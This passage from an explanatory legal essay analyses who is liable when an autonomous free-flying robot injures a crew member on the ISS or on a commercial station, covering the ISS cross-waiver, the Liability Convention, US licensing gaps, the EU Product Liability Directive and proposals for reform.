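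The *Agreement concerning cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998) builds on these treaties. Each partner registers the modules it provides and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals aboard. The European countries count as one partner, and the European Space Agency (ESA) registers their modules.

Article 16 of the agreement contains a cross-waiver, in which each partner country gives up its damage claims against the other partner countries, their contractors, suppliers, users and customers, and the employees of all of these. Each country must also make its own contractors and customers sign the same waiver. The waiver covers injury, damaged property and lost profits, "whatever the legal basis", as long as both the party that caused the damage and the party that suffered it were taking part in station activities. It explicitly includes claims under the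 Liability Convention. In the United States, the federal regulation *§ 1266.101 Scope* requires NASA to include the waiver in its agreements for such activities.

The waiver's stated aim is to encourage countries and companies to take part. Without it, a small robotics company could face a claim for an entire module. The agreement also says the waiver should be "broadly construed".

There are five exceptions:

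- claims between a partner country and its own contractors or customers, or among those contractors and customers
- claims for injury or death by the person concerned, or by their estate, survivors or anyone who takes over the claim after paying them, such as an insurer (but not a partner country)
- claims for damage caused by wilful misconduct
- intellectual property claims
- claims for damage that results from failing to pass the waiver on to contractors and customers.

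The list doesn't include negligence, however serious. If an operator negligently flies a robot into another partner's experiment and destroys it, the experiment's owner bears the loss.

#### Criminal cases

Each partner may prosecute its own nationals for what they do aboard. If someone's misconduct endangers another partner's national, or happens in or damages another partner's module, the affected country can ask for consultations. It may then prosecute the suspect if the suspect's country agrees, or if that country does not give an assurance within 90 days of the consultation that it will submit the case to its own prosecutors.

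These rules apply to people on the station and do not change the commander's authority to keep order aboard. A ground operator in Houston is under ordinary American law.

An honest lapse of attention would rarely lead to prosecution. But legal systems differ on when carelessness becomes a crime, and Germany can punish people for negligently injuring someone. An overseer who talks freely to a safety investigator may therefore be taking a legal risk that depends partly on the injured person's nationality.

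### The invented accident under these rules

Suppose first that NASA owns the free-flyer, a private American company supplied it, and both the overseer and the injured man are NASA employees working in an American module.

The Liability Convention doesn't apply because the man is a national of the launching country. The cross-waiver doesn't affect him either, since he is claiming for his own injury. His compensation depends on American law. Federal employees normally receive compensation for injuries at work without proving fault, and in return they can't sue the government for negligence. The man could still sue the robot's supplier in an American court, where he would have to show a defect or negligence. If the robot also damaged NASA's equipment case, NASA could claim against the supplier as far as their contract allows, because the cross-waiver doesn't apply between a partner and its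 own contractor.

If the injured man were instead a German employed by ESA, and the same robot hit him in Columbus, the European laboratory, the case would belong to ESA.

ESA can't recover the cost of its case from NASA or NASA's supplier, nor can it claim for the weeks of work it lost while his hand healed. If ESA pays for his treatment and takes over his claim, it still can't recover the money, because the agreement treats a partner's space agency as part of the partner country. A private insurer that paid for his treatment and took over his claim could recover the money.

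Germany would have great difficulty using the Liability Convention on his behalf:

- Article III requires damage to one launching country's object, or to people aboard it, by the object of *another* launching country. An American shuttle carried Columbus into orbit, so the United States is a launching country for both the robot and the laboratory.
- The convention excludes foreigners who are helping to operate the space object. If the object is the station, he probably was. If it is the robot alone, he was merely working next to it.
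- The cross-waiver covers claims by partner countries, and the exception is for claims "made by a natural person". Germany could reply that it was only presenting his claim, since the convention doesn't let him present it himself. The instruction to read the waiver broadly counts against that reply.

His own claim is stronger. He would probably turn first to whatever cover ESA provides as his employer, and could then sue the supplier in the United States or possibly in Germany. Suing NASA is riskier because the statute that allows negligence suits against the US government excludes claims arising in a foreign country, and in *Smith v. United States* (1993) the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to Antarctica, which no country governs. Courts could treat orbit the same way, although the American registration of many modules is a reason not to. The ISS agreement won't help him, because its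 waiver article creates no right to sue "where none would otherwise exist".

| Claim | All American | American robot, German victim in Columbus |
|---|---|---|
| The man, for his hand | Federal compensation; may sue the supplier | Cover from his employer; may sue the supplier, and perhaps NASA |
| His country, under the Liability Convention | None | Probably barred |
| The owner of the damaged case | The contract with the supplier decides | Waived |
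| Criminal case against the American overseer | United States | United States first; Germany or another affected partner in limited circumstances |

The table would change if somebody had driven the robot into him on purpose. Under the exception for wilful misconduct, ESA could then also claim for its case and its lost time.

### Commercial stations

The ISS waiver applies to activities under the ISS agreement, so it won't protect anyone on an independent commercial station. The owner, the robot's supplier and the customers will have to agree by contract on who can sue whom.

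Liability waivers may leave an injured person worse off. On the ISS, the waiver between the partners doesn't cover an individual's injury claim, but a private station owner could ask a visitor to sign that claim away before launch. Courts may refuse to enforce such a waiver, particularly after gross negligence, but the visitor would first have to pay a lawyer to find out. Visitors should ask to see this clause before they travel.

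The treaties would still apply between countries. If an American company registered its station in the United States, the US would have jurisdiction over it. A visiting foreign scientist who takes no part in running the station might be better placed under the Liability Convention than a professional astronaut who helps run it, but her country would still have to satisfy the rest of Article III.

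#### The gap in US licensing

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and continually supervise private stations, but no US agency clearly has the power to license what happens aboard one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launch and re-entry, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio use, and the Office of Space Commerce licenses remote sensing. That office's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) acknowledges that commercial inhabitable stations "fall outside of the existing legislative authorities".

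Policymakers have argued for more than a decade over who should fill this gap. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) recounts that in 2015 Congress told the Obama administration to produce a plan, and the administration chose the Department of Transportation. Republicans in Congress preferred the Department of Commerce, and their bill almost passed in 2018. A later attempt under President Biden stalled in 2023.

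The Trump administration is proceeding without a new law. Its "Space Commerce Certification" would let companies file one application for a single review across several agencies, and they would get an answer within 120 days if no agency raises a concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a "presumption of approval". In November 2026 the Office of Space Commerce chose four companies for a pilot from close to 40 submissions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Office of Space Commerce Picks 4 for Certification Pilot*. They are Cowboy Space Corp., Portal Space Systems, Starcloud and Redwire's subsidiary SpaceMD. Axiom Space, Vast and Starlab Space, which all plan commercial stations, are not among them.

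The pilot doesn't close the gap. Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and that a certification issued during it has no direct legal effect. The FAA and FCC can each decide whether to consider one, according to National Law Review's *Office of Space Commerce Launches Mission Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The Office of Space Commerce has since published a draft application form for comment, and its *Space Commerce Certification* page still warns applicants that they may need separate permission from other agencies.

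TechFreedom (2026), an American policy group, objects that Congress should write the process into law before the administration starts using it. The office says it should start now because companies can't wait months or years for rules, and because it can improve the process by working through real applications. The point about speed is fair, but a voluntary certificate is a weak form of supervision because a company that dislikes the conditions can decline to apply.

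The U.S. government has a financial interest in who is held liable, because it can be liable to other countries for objects that private companies launch from its territory. At a House hearing in July, a lawmaker warned of "potential financial liability for U.S. taxpayers", Aerospace America reported. The certification's stated concerns are national security, foreign policy, international obligations and safety, so it may do little for an injured crew member seeking compensation.

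#### Consent and insurance

US launch law requires companies to warn passengers in writing about the risks, tell them that the government hasn't certified the vehicle as safe, and get their written consent. Crew and passengers also waive claims against the US government, and the company must have insurance or other funds to cover claims by outsiders. In 2024 Congress extended until 2028 a ban on most FAA rules that would protect the people aboard.

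These duties apply to licensed launches and re-entries. A month spent working beside a robot on the station falls between the two, so the station's contracts will have to specify who insures against injuries during that time. A visitor who gives informed consent to spaceflight accepts some risk, but without a separate waiver she hasn't necessarily given up a claim against the supplier of a defective robot.

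### The EU's new product liability rules

A person hurt by a robot may find it easier to sue over a defective product than to prove that somebody was careless, but autonomy still makes proof difficult. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) explains that when no person operates or supervises a system, it is hard to connect a human act or omission to the output that caused the damage. The claimant then has to prove something about how the system behaves.

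The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is meant to make this easier. It applies to products placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and each member country must write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless. When deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider, among other things, any ability the product has to keep learning after sale.

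A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. It must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

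For the learned wide turn, a claim under the Liability Convention would require finding a careless person. Under the directive, the man could argue that a robot which teaches itself to swing heavy loads near people isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The supplier might answer that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. The directive keeps this defence but lets member countries restrict it, and it looks weak if a few weeks of simulated flying would have revealed the turn.

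The directive may not apply in orbit. It has no exclusion for space, and its application depends more on where a company supplied the product than on where the injury happened. Under EU rules on choosing between national laws, the first option is the law of the country where the victim habitually lives, provided that the product was marketed there. A German hurt by a free-flyer that an Italian company sold to a European customer would therefore have a reasonable argument that the directive applies. That argument would be weak if a New York company had built the robot for an American station and never offered it in Europe, as may be the case with the two-armed free-flyer Joy. Astrobee, launched in 2019, is too old to be covered unless a substantial modification makes it count as a new product.

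The directive would cover the injury to the man's hand but not the damage to the equipment case, since it excludes property used only for professional purposes. The ISS cross-waiver shouldn't block his claim, because he is an individual claiming for his own injury.

### Proposals for new rules

Most legal scholars who write about autonomous space systems think the existing rules leave a gap in liability. Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden (2021) consider three ways to close it: amending the Liability Convention, relying on countries' responsibility under Article VI, and applying general principles of international law.

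An amendment could define fault for autonomous systems or replace fault with strict liability. However, it would bind only the convention members that accepted it, and only once a majority had done so. The countries launching the most autonomous machines would have the most to lose by joining. Strict liability is also harder to justify in principle in orbit than on the ground. People on the ground get the stronger protection partly because they have no say in what flies over them, whereas two satellite owners have both chosen to be in orbit. An astronaut falls somewhere in between, because she chose to fly but probably didn't choose to share a module with a particular robot.

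Article VI's main attraction is that it needs no amendment. A country that let a company fly a robot without any real supervision may have broken its duty, whoever or whatever caused the accident. But if the country supervised properly, Article VI gives no help to the victim of an unforeseeable error. Nobody can be sure beforehand how a commission would apply general principles, which makes them flexible but also hard to rely on.

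Martin and Freeland suggest that future rules should take account of a machine's degree of automation, and they doubt that fault is always the right test for robots and AI. Their view seems right for machines that really act alone. But lawyers would argue over which mode a robot such as Joy was in at the moment of impact, and a supplier would gain by claiming whichever degree of automation carried the least liability.

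Bratu and Freeland (2022) make recommendations for AI in space that take account of the European approach. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew part of that approach, its separate proposal for an AI liability directive, so liability now depends more on the product rules.

Much of this debate concerns collisions between different countries' satellites, where fault is the main obstacle to compensation. Rewriting Article III would do little for the man with the crushed hand. If he was American, the convention would still exclude him, and if he was German, the cross-waiver would probably still stop his country from using the convention. He would gain more from a contract requiring the station operator to pay for any injury its robots cause, without proof of fault, and to recover the money from the supplier if the supplier was to blame. He then wouldn't have to prove in court why the robot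 turned. Station operators would object to the cost and might have trouble finding an insurer, since so few free-flyers have worked near people. A cap on the payments would reduce both problems.
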